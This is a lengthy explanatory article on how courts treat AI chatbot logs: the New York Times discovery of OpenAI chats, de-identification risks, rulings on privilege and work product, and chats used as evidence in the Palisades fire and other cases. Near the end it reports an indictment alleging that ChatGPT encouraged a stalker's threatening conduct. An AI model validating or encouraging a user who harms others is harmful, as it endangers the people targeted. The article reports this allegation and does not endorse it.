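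OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein found users' privacy interests weaker here, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them lawfully. Six months later, the Supreme Court in *Chatrie* was more protective of the privacy of data people store with companies. The decision probably would not have changed Stein's result, since *Chatrie* concerned police searches, and civil courts routinely order people to produce things that are plainly private.

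Stein asked only whether Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", and found that they were neither. Another judge could therefore approve a narrower search in a similar case without contradicting him.

### What has happened since

OpenAI produced the sample on December 15, 2025, before Stein had ruled. Wang called the data "unusable" because an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. OpenAI supplied a more readable version on January 22, 2026.

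In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on a way to de-identify these logs too. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the chats date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text.

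| Collection | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chats kept under the May 2025 order | Chats from April to September 2025 that OpenAI would have deleted, except European and UK ones | OpenAI stores them; not handed over as of October 2025 |
| Sample of 20 million | Consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 | Produced in December 2025, and again with fewer redactions in January 2026 |
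| Collections of 78 million and 10 million | Chats from before the filter | Ordered in March 2026 |

On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. They allege that OpenAI already had tools to search its logs for their articles while it claimed for two years that it couldn't. They also say that it replaced over a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to instruct the jury that the logs would have shown substantial copying.

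This is one side's account, and much of the supporting testimony is blacked out. The motion's total of more than two million replaced conversations is also somewhat higher than the sum of the figures it gives. OpenAI did not immediately respond when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about the motion, and it has denied wrongdoing in the past. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the 20 million chats. No ruling on the motion appears to be public as of early December.

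According to the motion, OpenAI told the plaintiffs in May 2026 that the collection of 78 million chats had been on a computer they could inspect since April 2025. If so, OpenAI had spent months arguing that disclosure would violate its users' privacy while the plaintiffs already had access to the data, apparently without either side realising it.

The motion also creates a conflict for providers that promise users they will delete chats on a schedule. If they expect to be sued, they may have to break that promise or face sanctions. They can avoid this conflict by not recording the chats.

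### What removing names does and does not do

Any one conversation is unlikely to be in the sample of 20 million. If OpenAI drew the sample evenly from 20 billion conversations (an illustrative figure), each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Someone with 500 conversations in that period would have about a 39% chance that at least one was included (1 − 0.999^500).

OpenAI says its process is meant to remove or mask personally identifying and other private information. Software can do this fairly well for email addresses and phone numbers, which have a recognisable form, but less well for descriptions of people's lives. If a woman wrote that her husband was the only dentist in Millbrook, removing the town's name would hide her from most strangers, but a neighbour would still recognise her, and someone with a list of small-town dentists might find her in an afternoon.

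In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with each person's name replaced by a number. Reporters at the *New York Times* still identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Lilburn, Georgia, partly from her searches for local landscapers and for people who shared her surname. This was easier because AOL had kept each person's searches together. A sample of separate conversations offers fewer clues, although one long chat can contain many.

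AI has since made this kind of detective work much easier. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews that Anthropic had published without names, in which its chatbot asked scientists about their work. Li used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific publications, and in some cases identified the person interviewed. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish their work, so a quarter is too high an estimate for ordinary ChatGPT users, most of whom have left no public record that matches their chats.

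Even a low rate could matter. If one conversation in 10,000 had enough detail to identify its author, the sample would contain 2,000 such conversations. Someone could also learn more than a name. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess facts such as their age, income and location. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Many guesses were still right after a commercial tool had removed the obvious identifiers from the comments.

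Removing more text helps protect users but can make the chats less useful as evidence. OpenAI's first attempt removed so much that the plaintiffs couldn't use the result. The plaintiffs said the second version still hid the names and web addresses of their own newspapers. A program that deletes the word "Times" from a chat about the news can still leave in a phrase like "the only dentist in town", because it searches for names and not for other facts that identify someone.

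The restrictions on access therefore probably protect users more than the redactions do. OpenAI says its controls are designed to stop the *Times* from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant. The plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to identify anyone and could ruin their careers by breaking a protective order. These measures work less well against a hacker or a careless expert witness, and each additional collection gives more people access to more chats.

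### Whether users can object

When a court considers ordering a provider to keep or disclose users' chats, those users have an interest in the outcome but are not parties to the case. To be heard, they usually have to ask the judge for permission to intervene, which means joining the case for a limited purpose.

Two ChatGPT users tried this after the May 2025 order. Belanger (2025), in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, reports that Wang rejected the first user's request because he had filed it for his company without a lawyer, which companies may not do. The second, Aidan Hunt, represented himself and said he sometimes sent ChatGPT highly sensitive personal and commercial information. He also said he had learned only from an online forum that OpenAI was keeping chats it had promised to delete. He asked Wang to cancel the order, or at least to exempt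 anonymous chats and conversations about medical, financial, legal and other personal matters.

Wang refused because she considered the privacy rights of individual users a "collateral issue" in a copyright case, and thought Hunt's arguments would only delay it. She also rejected his description of the order as a "nationwide mass surveillance program", writing, "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency." She had a point, since the order made a private company store records and did not give them to the police. But it created a large store of chats that users believed were gone, and the police could ask for them.

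Wang noted that nobody had yet given any chats to the news organisations, which left open whether a user might have a stronger case after disclosure. De-identification makes such a case harder, because a user can't easily show that her conversation is among the 20 million. OpenAI would have to search for it, and if de-identification worked properly, the company might not be able to tell her whether it was there.

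A person is in a stronger position when the subpoena is for their own account. If the husband's lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI for the woman's records, she could ask the court to cancel the subpoena because it sought her private information.

Everyone else depends on the provider to argue for their privacy. OpenAI repeatedly raised its users' privacy, and Wang accepted that the users' interest was sincere and weighed it. But Hunt feared that OpenAI might stop defending that interest in order to save money, settle quickly or protect its reputation. OpenAI's interests mostly matched its users' in this case, because it also had commercial reasons to keep the logs from the *Times*. A provider's interests would conflict with its users' if it wanted to use their chats to defend itself.

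Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Belanger that AI companies should notify users promptly when someone demands their information and regularly publish figures on such demands. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests but not on civil ones, so outsiders can't tell how often a spouse, an employer or a business rival has tried to get someone's chats.

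## Whether talking to a chatbot can be privileged

The woman could keep a chat from her husband's lawyer if it were privileged. A privilege lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of evidence, even if they would help the other side. Attorney-client privilege covers what a client and lawyer tell each other in confidence so that the client can get legal advice.

US courts separately protect work product, which is material someone prepares for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court recognised this protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in which a lawyer for the family of a crewman killed when a tugboat sank demanded the other side's notes of interviews with the survivors. Work product protection is weaker than privilege. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that an opponent can overcome it by showing substantial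 need and undue hardship, though courts protect opinions and strategy more strongly than facts.

Unlike the Fourth Amendment right to a warrant, both can keep chats from prosecutors who have a valid warrant, and from a spouse or a business rival. But attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than Fourth Amendment protection.

### Heppner: a client who acted alone

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to prepare reports on what the government might charge and how he might answer. When the FBI arrested him that November, agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these conversations, so prosecutors did not need Anthropic's copies.

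Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that neither protection applied. Attorney-client privilege applies only to communications between a client and a lawyer that they made to get legal advice, meant to keep confidential, and did keep confidential.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the claim. That is a little too simple, because a client's private notes for a meeting with her lawyer can be privileged even though she wrote them alone. Rakoff distinguished such notes because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party, so Rakoff's answer on the first element depends on the second.

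On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025. In it, Anthropic told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used this data for training, and might disclose it to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. The opinion does not discuss Heppner's account settings or whether anyone at Anthropic had read the chats.

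Rakoff found the third element, purpose, a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them, and he later gave them the results. But they conceded they had not told him to do it. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users it cannot give any. Handing the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

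Some of what Heppner typed had come from his lawyers. Rakoff held that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This part of the ruling is the most worrying for ordinary clients, because someone who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot to ask what it means may lose privilege she already had.

The work-product claim failed for different reasons. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, so he asked whether a lawyer had prepared or requested the documents, or whether they revealed the defence lawyers' strategy. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he made them.

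Heppner also cited a federal criminal rule that protects documents a defendant makes during his own defence. Rakoff found the rule irrelevant because it limits what a defendant must hand over in discovery, and the FBI had seized these documents with a warrant.

### Warner: a litigant without a lawyer

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled the other way on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment dispute with Gilbarco, and Patti denied the company's demand for everything about her use of AI tools in the case.

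The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared "by another party or its representative". A litigant without a lawyer is a party, so Patti did not need to ask whether a lawyer had directed Warner. Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up any protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", and that a person loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to let an adversary obtain it.

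The last remark is the weakest part of his reasoning, since OpenAI employs people who can read chats, but his result doesn't depend on it. Attorney-client privilege protects a confidential relationship, so sharing the communication with almost any outsider can end the privilege. Work-product protection is meant to keep one side from reading the other's preparation, and storing a copy on OpenAI's servers does not give that preparation to Gilbarco. The answer might change for someone who used ChatGPT to prepare a lawsuit against OpenAI.

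*Warner* is a limited precedent because Patti also found the demand late, irrelevant and out of proportion to the case. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that he did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied.

The two rulings conflict less than some summaries suggest. In *Heppner*, Rakoff discussed waiver only for attorney-client privilege. He found that Heppner's documents had never been work product, so there was no work-product protection to waive. But Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the ruling as holding that sharing material with AI waives work-product protection. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends the decision, describes it the same way. The two courts do disagree about whether a party's own preparation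 counts as work product when no lawyer asked for it.

### Later rulings

Most later decisions have favoured the user on that point. In Colorado, Archie Morgan was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that the rule could protect his AI-assisted preparation. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas Morgan was both client and advocate.

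She also rejected the idea that a provider's access ends all confidentiality. She suggested that, by that logic, everyone with a Gmail account would have given up any right to privacy in their email. She thought the case for privacy might be stronger for chatbots, because companies design them to invite candid disclosure. But Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with the employer's confidential documents, because he could not show how the name would reveal his strategy.

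On June 4, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs of a man defending himself against a lender. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, the lender said it wanted to examine the "basis, accuracy and authenticity" of his claims. The man called the demand a fishing expedition.

A Texas judge had gone further the day before, protecting the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman whose company had lawyers. Spencer Fane reports that the judge considered *Heppner* irrelevant because a Texas rule expressly covers material a party prepares. The company still had to disclose which discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT, including any it had received under a protective order.

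A Massachusetts case shows that a small difference in the facts can matter. A man in a loan dispute emailed the loan documents to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent back a draft letter. His lawyer was not involved. The judge refused work-product protection and distinguished *Morgan*, according to New England Biz Law Update (2026).

In the most recent decision, on October 21, a federal court in Florida refused to protect all of a defendant's AI conversations as a group, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). He could still claim protection for particular documents if he had evidence that he prepared them for the litigation, even if no lawyer had directed him to. This seems the most sensible approach so far, because the same account may hold both legal drafts and conversations unrelated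 to the case.

Expert witnesses get less protection. In an environmental case against Shell, a Connecticut magistrate judge ordered one side to produce the prompts its expert had used to select documents for her report. She was going to testify about her conclusions, so the other side was entitled to test her method. That order was on hold in July while a district judge considered an objection.

No court appears to have decided whether a client's chats on a business account are privileged. *Morgan* comes closest, because the judge set conditions for either side to give confidential documents to an AI provider. The provider's contract must bar it from storing or using inputs for training and from disclosing them to others, except where the service requires it, and must let the user have the material deleted. She acknowledged that these conditions ruled out most free and cheap tools, and that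 a person without a lawyer probably could not afford the alternatives.

Good contract terms, including zero data retention, would answer Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but Claude still would not be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government therefore expects a non-lawyer's chats to fail the other two elements of privilege even on an enterprise account. But National Law Review argues that *Heppner* depended on consumer terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction, so changing either fact changes the analysis.

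### Kim: privilege claims after a warrant

Heppner's dispute was over documents the FBI already had. Richard Kim, a former Goldman Sachs employee charged with defrauding investors in his company, Zero Edge, tried to stop prosecutors from getting his chats at all. On June 15, 2026, his lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to quash the prosecutors' warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal privileged work product and his discussions with them. *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reports that Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

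Kim said he had used AI for "case-related research". The government answered, much as Rakoff had, that a chatbot is not a lawyer, gives no legal advice and offers no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. According to *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), Schofield refused to quash the warrant, did not decide which side was right, and left Kim free to claim privilege over specific items later.

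Her approach makes sense, because a judge can't tell whether a chat is privileged without knowing what is in it. But prosecutors might read the defence's plans before anyone objects. In Heppner's case, the two sides had agreed that the government would not read the disputed documents until Rakoff ruled. Prosecutors can also have a filter team, lawyers who are not working on the case, remove privileged material first. Neither arrangement helps much unless someone points out what may be privileged, which a secrecy order can prevent.

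### One question, typed three ways

Suppose the woman has hired a divorce lawyer, and someone asks ChatGPT, "How would a custody judge see a message saying 'Some nights I want to kill him'?" Her husband's lawyer demands the conversation.

If the woman typed it at home on her own initiative, attorney-client privilege would probably fail, for the reasons in *Heppner*. Work-product protection is a better argument, since she was preparing for a case that had already begun. Much would depend on her state's rule. The Texas decision would help her, but a court that shared Rakoff's view would order her to produce the chat. Her position might be stronger if she had no lawyer, because she could then rely on *Warner* and *Morgan* directly.

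Her chats might be privileged if her lawyer had asked her to use ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting. Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had directed Heppner, Claude "might arguably" have worked like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a law firm understand a client's finances. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls the remark an invitation to lawyers.

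*Kovel* covers someone who helps the lawyer give advice, but not an accountant whose own advice the client wants. Asking ChatGPT to put a year of text messages in order for the lawyer fits that rule fairly well, while asking it how a judge will rule fits badly, even if the lawyer suggested the question. Consumer terms could still defeat confidentiality. The work-product claim would be much stronger, since even Rakoff's test covers material that a client prepares at her lawyer's request.

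A lawyer has the best protection if she types the question herself, on a business account whose provider has promised confidentiality. The chat then records her own thinking about a pending case, which *Hickman* protected. If the chat includes something her client told her in confidence, she can argue that the provider is like any other firm that handles her files under contract.

None of this would protect the original message from March, because the woman did not write it to get advice from a lawyer or prepare a case. Discussing it with a lawyer later does not make it privileged.

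### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman proposed protecting messages like that one. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats, he wrote on X that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor", and suggested something like an "AI privilege". OpenAI later said it was lobbying policymakers for similar protection.

The best precedent for a chatbot privilege is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had shot a man, and his family sued her. The Supreme Court protected her counselling sessions with a social worker, reasoning that people will not speak freely in therapy if a court may hear what they said. Many people now confide in chatbots too, and a privilege that covers only conversations with professionals favours people who can afford a therapist.

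Altman's comparison with doctors is weakened by the fact that federal courts generally do not recognise a doctor-patient privilege, although most states do. The larger objection is that a chatbot has no professional duties to its users. Rakoff quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship". Lawyers can lose their licences for betraying clients, and no such penalty exists for chatbots. Lawmakers could instead impose duties of confidentiality on the company, but these would be hard to reconcile with letting reviewers read chats and training models on them.

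A privilege also removes evidence that may be true and important. In *Jaffee*, the Court thought little evidence would be lost, because without the privilege patients would not have said the damaging things. That argument is weaker for chatbots, at least for now. People already confide in them without a privilege, and most do not know that a court can obtain the chats. Protecting those chats would hide evidence that exists anyway, without making many people more candid. The argument would become stronger if publicity about cases like Heppner's made people afraid to confide in chatbots.

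A broad privilege would also benefit AI companies. OpenAI has already cited its users' privacy in resisting the demand for 20 million conversations. With such a privilege, it could have told the Tumbler Ridge families that it had no right to release the shooter's chats, which may be the best evidence of what the company knew. Any workable law would need to stop providers from using their customers' privilege to defend themselves, and to make exceptions for threats and for people seeking help with a crime.

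No American legislature appears to have enacted an AI privilege as of early December 2026. Federal courts could create one without Congress, as the Supreme Court did for therapists, but Rakoff's use of Robbins's article suggests that at least one influential judge would refuse. A narrower law might have a better chance, such as one protecting chats with a counselling service whose licensed staff supervise the software and are accountable for its mistakes.

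## How chat logs are used as evidence against users

Few chats are privileged, so prosecutors can try to use most of the ones investigators obtain. Investigators often get them without contacting the AI company.

### Phones, accounts, providers and referrals

The simplest way for police to get a chat log is to ask to search the suspect's phone. Michael Price, a lawyer at the US association of criminal defence lawyers, told the *Washington Post* that "most people consent", and added that they shouldn't (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one they have taken from someone under arrest, but a suspect who agrees to the search gives up that protection.

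Investigators can also read a user's chats on a phone or laptop that is still signed in to ChatGPT, which shows the whole saved history, including conversations typed on other devices. Scrolling through the app may load chats from OpenAI's servers, and a warrant for the phone alone does not clearly cover those.

If the police get a chat log from the provider, usually with a warrant, it can come with login times and IP addresses that help show who was typing. If the provider reported the user, the police start with the passages that worried its reviewers, so a detective's first impression may come from the worst things the user wrote.

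### The *Washington Post*'s review

Waldvogel and De Vynck searched public records and local news stories for the *Post* and found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over the two years to August 2026. The true number is probably much higher, because police and civil litigants do not have to present everything they obtain, and this kind of search misses cases no reporter covered. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI alone gave governments content from several times as many accounts as the search found cases.

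The criminal cases include vandalism, stalking and fraud, and investigators got the chats in a different way each time. In the vandalism case, a student let the police search his phone. OpenAI reported the stalker. In the fraud case, agents with a warrant took Bradley Heppner's conversations from his devices, and he was convicted of securities fraud and wire fraud in May.

In the civil cases, lawyers obtained the logs through discovery. A teenager identified as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, claiming that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against the fourth. One of his lawyers said the chats had "no bearing" on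 either decision.

When a tyre salesman in Michigan was sued by his former employer, his lawyer offered a complete search of his devices to show that the salesman had nothing to hide. The employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. In August a judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees, calling his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had deliberately held back information.

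### Getting a chat in front of a jury

Suppose the detective investigating the stabbing arrests the woman, and prosecutors want the jury to see "Some nights I want to kill him." Most states have evidence rules similar to the federal ones.

The message must first be relevant, meaning it makes a fact that matters in the case more or less likely. It meets this low standard because a person who wrote that sentence is at least slightly more likely to have attacked her husband than someone who didn't.

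Prosecutors must then show that the record is genuine. They need only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that it is what they claim. In the Palisades fire case, *Trial Memorandum* (Williams, O'Brien and Kim, 2026) states that an investigator who knows the case can vouch for digital evidence such as ChatGPT records. A provider can also certify its own records in writing.

A certificate shows which account a message came from, but not who typed it. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Facebook's certificate did not prove who had written a set of chats, although prosecutors had enough other evidence to link the chats to the defendant. The woman's husband knows her passcode, so her lawyer could suggest that he wrote the message. Prosecutors could answer with login records from her workplace, details that only she knew, and her sister's account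 of what she had confided. If a reasonable juror could find from this evidence that she wrote the message, the judge would let the jury decide.

The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but the federal rules do not treat a party's own statement as hearsay when the other side offers it, even if the statement is not a confession. Williams and colleagues relied on this rule for the defendant's ChatGPT entries, but the defence would not agree.

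The rule lets prosecutors use the woman's messages against her, but it doesn't let her use them in her own defense. If she had also written "I would never hurt him" and offered that message as evidence, prosecutors could object to it as hearsay. She might still get it admitted under an exception for statements about a person's current feelings or plans, which either side can use. If prosecutors showed the jury part of a conversation, she could also ask the judge to admit any other part that fairness required. Since December 2023, the federal rule has allowed this even over a hearsay objection.

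Many prompts are questions, and a question often asserts nothing. The hearsay rule may therefore not apply to a prompt such as "What sentence do people get for stabbing someone?"

A judge can exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Midpage's *L.C. v. State of California* (2025) summarises an earlier ruling that describes this danger as the risk that a decision will be based on emotion. Under a separate rule, prosecutors cannot use someone's past misconduct to show bad character, but they may use it to show motive, intent or a plan.

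### What the chatbot wrote

The user did not write the model's half of the conversation, so it needs separate treatment. The hearsay rule covers statements by people, so it probably does not apply to text that a program generates. But prosecutors still need a good reason to show that text to the jury.

The usual reason is context. If the woman replied "yes, exactly" to a message from ChatGPT, jurors could not understand her reply without seeing that message. Prosecutors might then argue that she had adopted the model's words as her own. That argument would be reasonable if she had agreed with one clear sentence, but much less so if she had typed "thanks" after a page of text she may not have read.

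Using an output to prove that its contents are true is harder to justify. If a user writes that some nights she wants to kill her husband, ChatGPT might save a memory that reads "User wants to kill her husband". Omitting "some nights" turns a complaint into an intention. Prosecutors who have the original message have no good reason to rely on the paraphrase, and a judge should be wary of it if they don't have the original.

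A chatbot's refusal can also mislead jurors. Jurors in the Palisades trial heard that the defendant had sworn at ChatGPT when it told him the scenes he wanted were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). News Times (2026) reports that they saw a transcript in which the chatbot said such scenes were against company policy. His swearing may be evidence of his temper, but the refusal shows only how OpenAI had set its rules for images, which might also have stopped someone illustrating a disaster novel.

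### The Palisades fire: chats as evidence of motive

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve 2024, an Uber driver named Jonathan Rinderknecht walked up a hill above Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles. Prosecutors accused him of lighting a fire there that smouldered underground for a week and then flared up as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. They charged him with two counts of arson and one of setting timber on fire. His lawyers accepted that he was there but denied that he started the fire.

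Prosecutors used Rinderknecht's chats mainly to explain why he might have started the fire. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* that the lead agent, Michael Montevidoni, had reviewed more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT. Montevidoni testified that Rinderknecht used it as a "diary" and had asked, "Why am I so angry all the time?" Williams and colleagues counted more than 50 entries about his feelings for a former co-worker in the days before New Year's Eve. According to Newsday (2026), prosecutors also used their opening statement to show jurors a prompt he had written months earlier for a picture of "a burning forest" with people fleeing it.

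In April, Judge Anne Hwang refused to suppress the evidence that agents had found with their warrants, including ChatGPT images of a burning city on Rinderknecht's phone (Clough, 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). In May, she barred the images from the trial. Defence lawyer Steve Haney said this was important to his client because the images were "very, very prejudicial" (Associated Press, 2026). Jurors still read the prompts Rinderknecht had typed to generate them. That seems a sensible compromise, because the prompts show the same interest in fire with less emotional force than the images.

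Hwang also told jurors that the chats were evidence only of Rinderknecht's possible motive, state of mind or intent, and not that he had lit the fire. Some were weak evidence even of these. According to Montevidoni, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 for the address of DoorDash's chief executive, saying he was going to kill him. The request is alarming, but he made it at least five months after the fire.

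About a week after agents interviewed Rinderknecht and took his devices, he asked in another chat how to make sure he had deleted everything from his iCloud account. Prosecutors could argue, as the tyre company did in Michigan, that he was trying to destroy evidence. An innocent person might also panic when federal agents start reading his private files, so the question is suspicious but not conclusive.

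The best-known chat is the most ambiguous. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government alleged in charging documents that the defendant had asked, "Are you at fault if a fire is [lit] because of your cigarettes". He may have feared he had started a fire by accident, which would normally not be arson, because the arson charges require intent or wilful disregard of the likely damage. Or he may have been preparing an innocent explanation for a fire he had set on purpose.

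The question alone does not show which reading is right. Prosecutors had a government engineer run about 500 tests with cigarettes and vegetation, and none started a fire. The true ignition rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500), and conditions on the hill may have differed. But the tests make a cigarette an unlikely cause, and so make the innocent reading of the chat less plausible.

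Rinderknecht's first trial ended in a mistrial on June 26, 2026, with 10 of the 12 jurors favouring acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn't Guilty* (2026). A second jury convicted him on both arson counts on November 20. His sentencing is set for March 17, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026).

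### The smashed windshields: close to a confession

In August 2025 someone damaged 17 cars in a campus car park in Springfield, Missouri. The police suspected Ryan Schaefer, a student at Missouri State University, and woke him one day in September. According to their report, he agreed to let them search his phone.

They found a ChatGPT conversation from about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage. Schaefer had asked how much trouble he was in and what would happen if he had smashed up several cars. Later he typed, "Is there any way they could know it was me".

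He never stated that he had done it, and people use "what if" to introduce a hypothetical. But he wrote within hours of the damage, described the same kind of crime and feared that someone would identify him. "It was me" makes little sense unless he had done something. The chat is much stronger evidence than Rinderknecht's anger because it is about the crime itself.

Several days after the search, the police arrested him based on these messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided what the chat meant. One of his lawyers, Adam Woody, described such conversations as thoughts and feelings that people "don't believe anybody else is going to see", but did not publicly offer an innocent reading of the chat.

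### The Florida stalking case: alleged plans

A Florida case began in May 2026, when the FBI told police in Palm Beach County that OpenAI had reported a user, whom court documents identify as Darren Zhou. According to a police affidavit, he had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He allegedly described waiting by her car until she came back from volleyball practice and then shooting her.

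The police identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts since they broke up. One read, "Cant wait to smell you". Prosecutors charged him with stalking and making electronic threats, relying on both the texts and the chats. The police argued that the chats made the threats more credible.

Zhou pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation. His lawyer declined to comment, so any defence he might have raised is not public. The plea establishes that he committed the offences he admitted, but not that he would have carried out the plan in the affidavit. He was not charged with attempted murder, which generally requires a substantial step towards the killing beyond describing it.

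The texts also put prosecutors in a better position than in the case of the Florida woman who allegedly threatened a sheriff's office while talking to Claude. Zhou had contacted the person he was writing about, so the chats helped explain what he meant by his messages to that person, and prosecutors did not have to argue that typing to a chatbot was itself a threat.

### What a log can and cannot prove

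A chat log is good evidence that someone using an account typed certain words at a certain time, but much less reliable evidence of what that person meant or later did. The table lists common innocent explanations for an incriminating chat and the evidence that could test each one.

| Explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | Whether the subject was in the news, and whether the user did anything about it afterwards |
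| Fiction | Drafts, character names and earlier requests about the same story |
| Role-play | Instructions at the start of the chat that set up a scene or a persona |
| Someone else typed it | Login addresses, device records, and who knew the passcode |
| Missing context | The whole conversation, including replies and edited prompts |
| The chatbot suggested it | Who first raised the idea, and whether the user took it up |

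Any of these checks can fail. A real plan can look like a story, and some people tell a chatbot they are writing a novel because they expect it to refuse otherwise.

Selective quotation is a particular problem with long logs. If only one in 200 of Rinderknecht's 8,000 interactions sounded sinister, prosecutors would still have had 40 to choose from. OpenAI made a similar complaint when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI said the lawsuit used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that the chatbot had "relentlessly validated" what Adam said, and the same log could support both claims.

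A chatbot's questions can also lead a user to write something that later looks like a plan. If the woman wrote "Some nights I want to kill him" and ChatGPT asked what she imagined doing, she might describe it. An excerpt with only her answer would look far worse than the full exchange. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* describes the federal indictment of a Pittsburgh man accused of harassing 11 women. The indictment alleges that ChatGPT, which he called his "therapist", encouraged him to keep running his threat-filled podcast and to visit more gyms to meet women. Encouragement from a program would not normally excuse a crime, but it could affect how a judge sees the user's intentions or decides on a sentence.

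How much a chat proves also depends on the other evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman who stabbed her husband would be ten times as likely to have written that sentence as a woman in a similar marriage who did not stab hers. If the other evidence gave a 1% chance that the wife was the attacker, the message would raise it to about 9%. If the other evidence put the chance at 50%, the message would raise it to about 91%.

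### Chats compared with search history

Prosecutors have used search histories for years, and they raise some of the same problems as chat logs. Montevidoni found it suspicious that Rinderknecht had repeatedly searched for news of the Palisades fire right after it broke out. Haney answered that many people were doing the same.

A chat usually reveals more than a search, because people explain the background to their question and respond to the answer. Price told the *Post* that with a chat, "There's no guessing at what your thought process is". That is true of some conversations, but interpreting the cigarette question took as much guesswork as interpreting any search.

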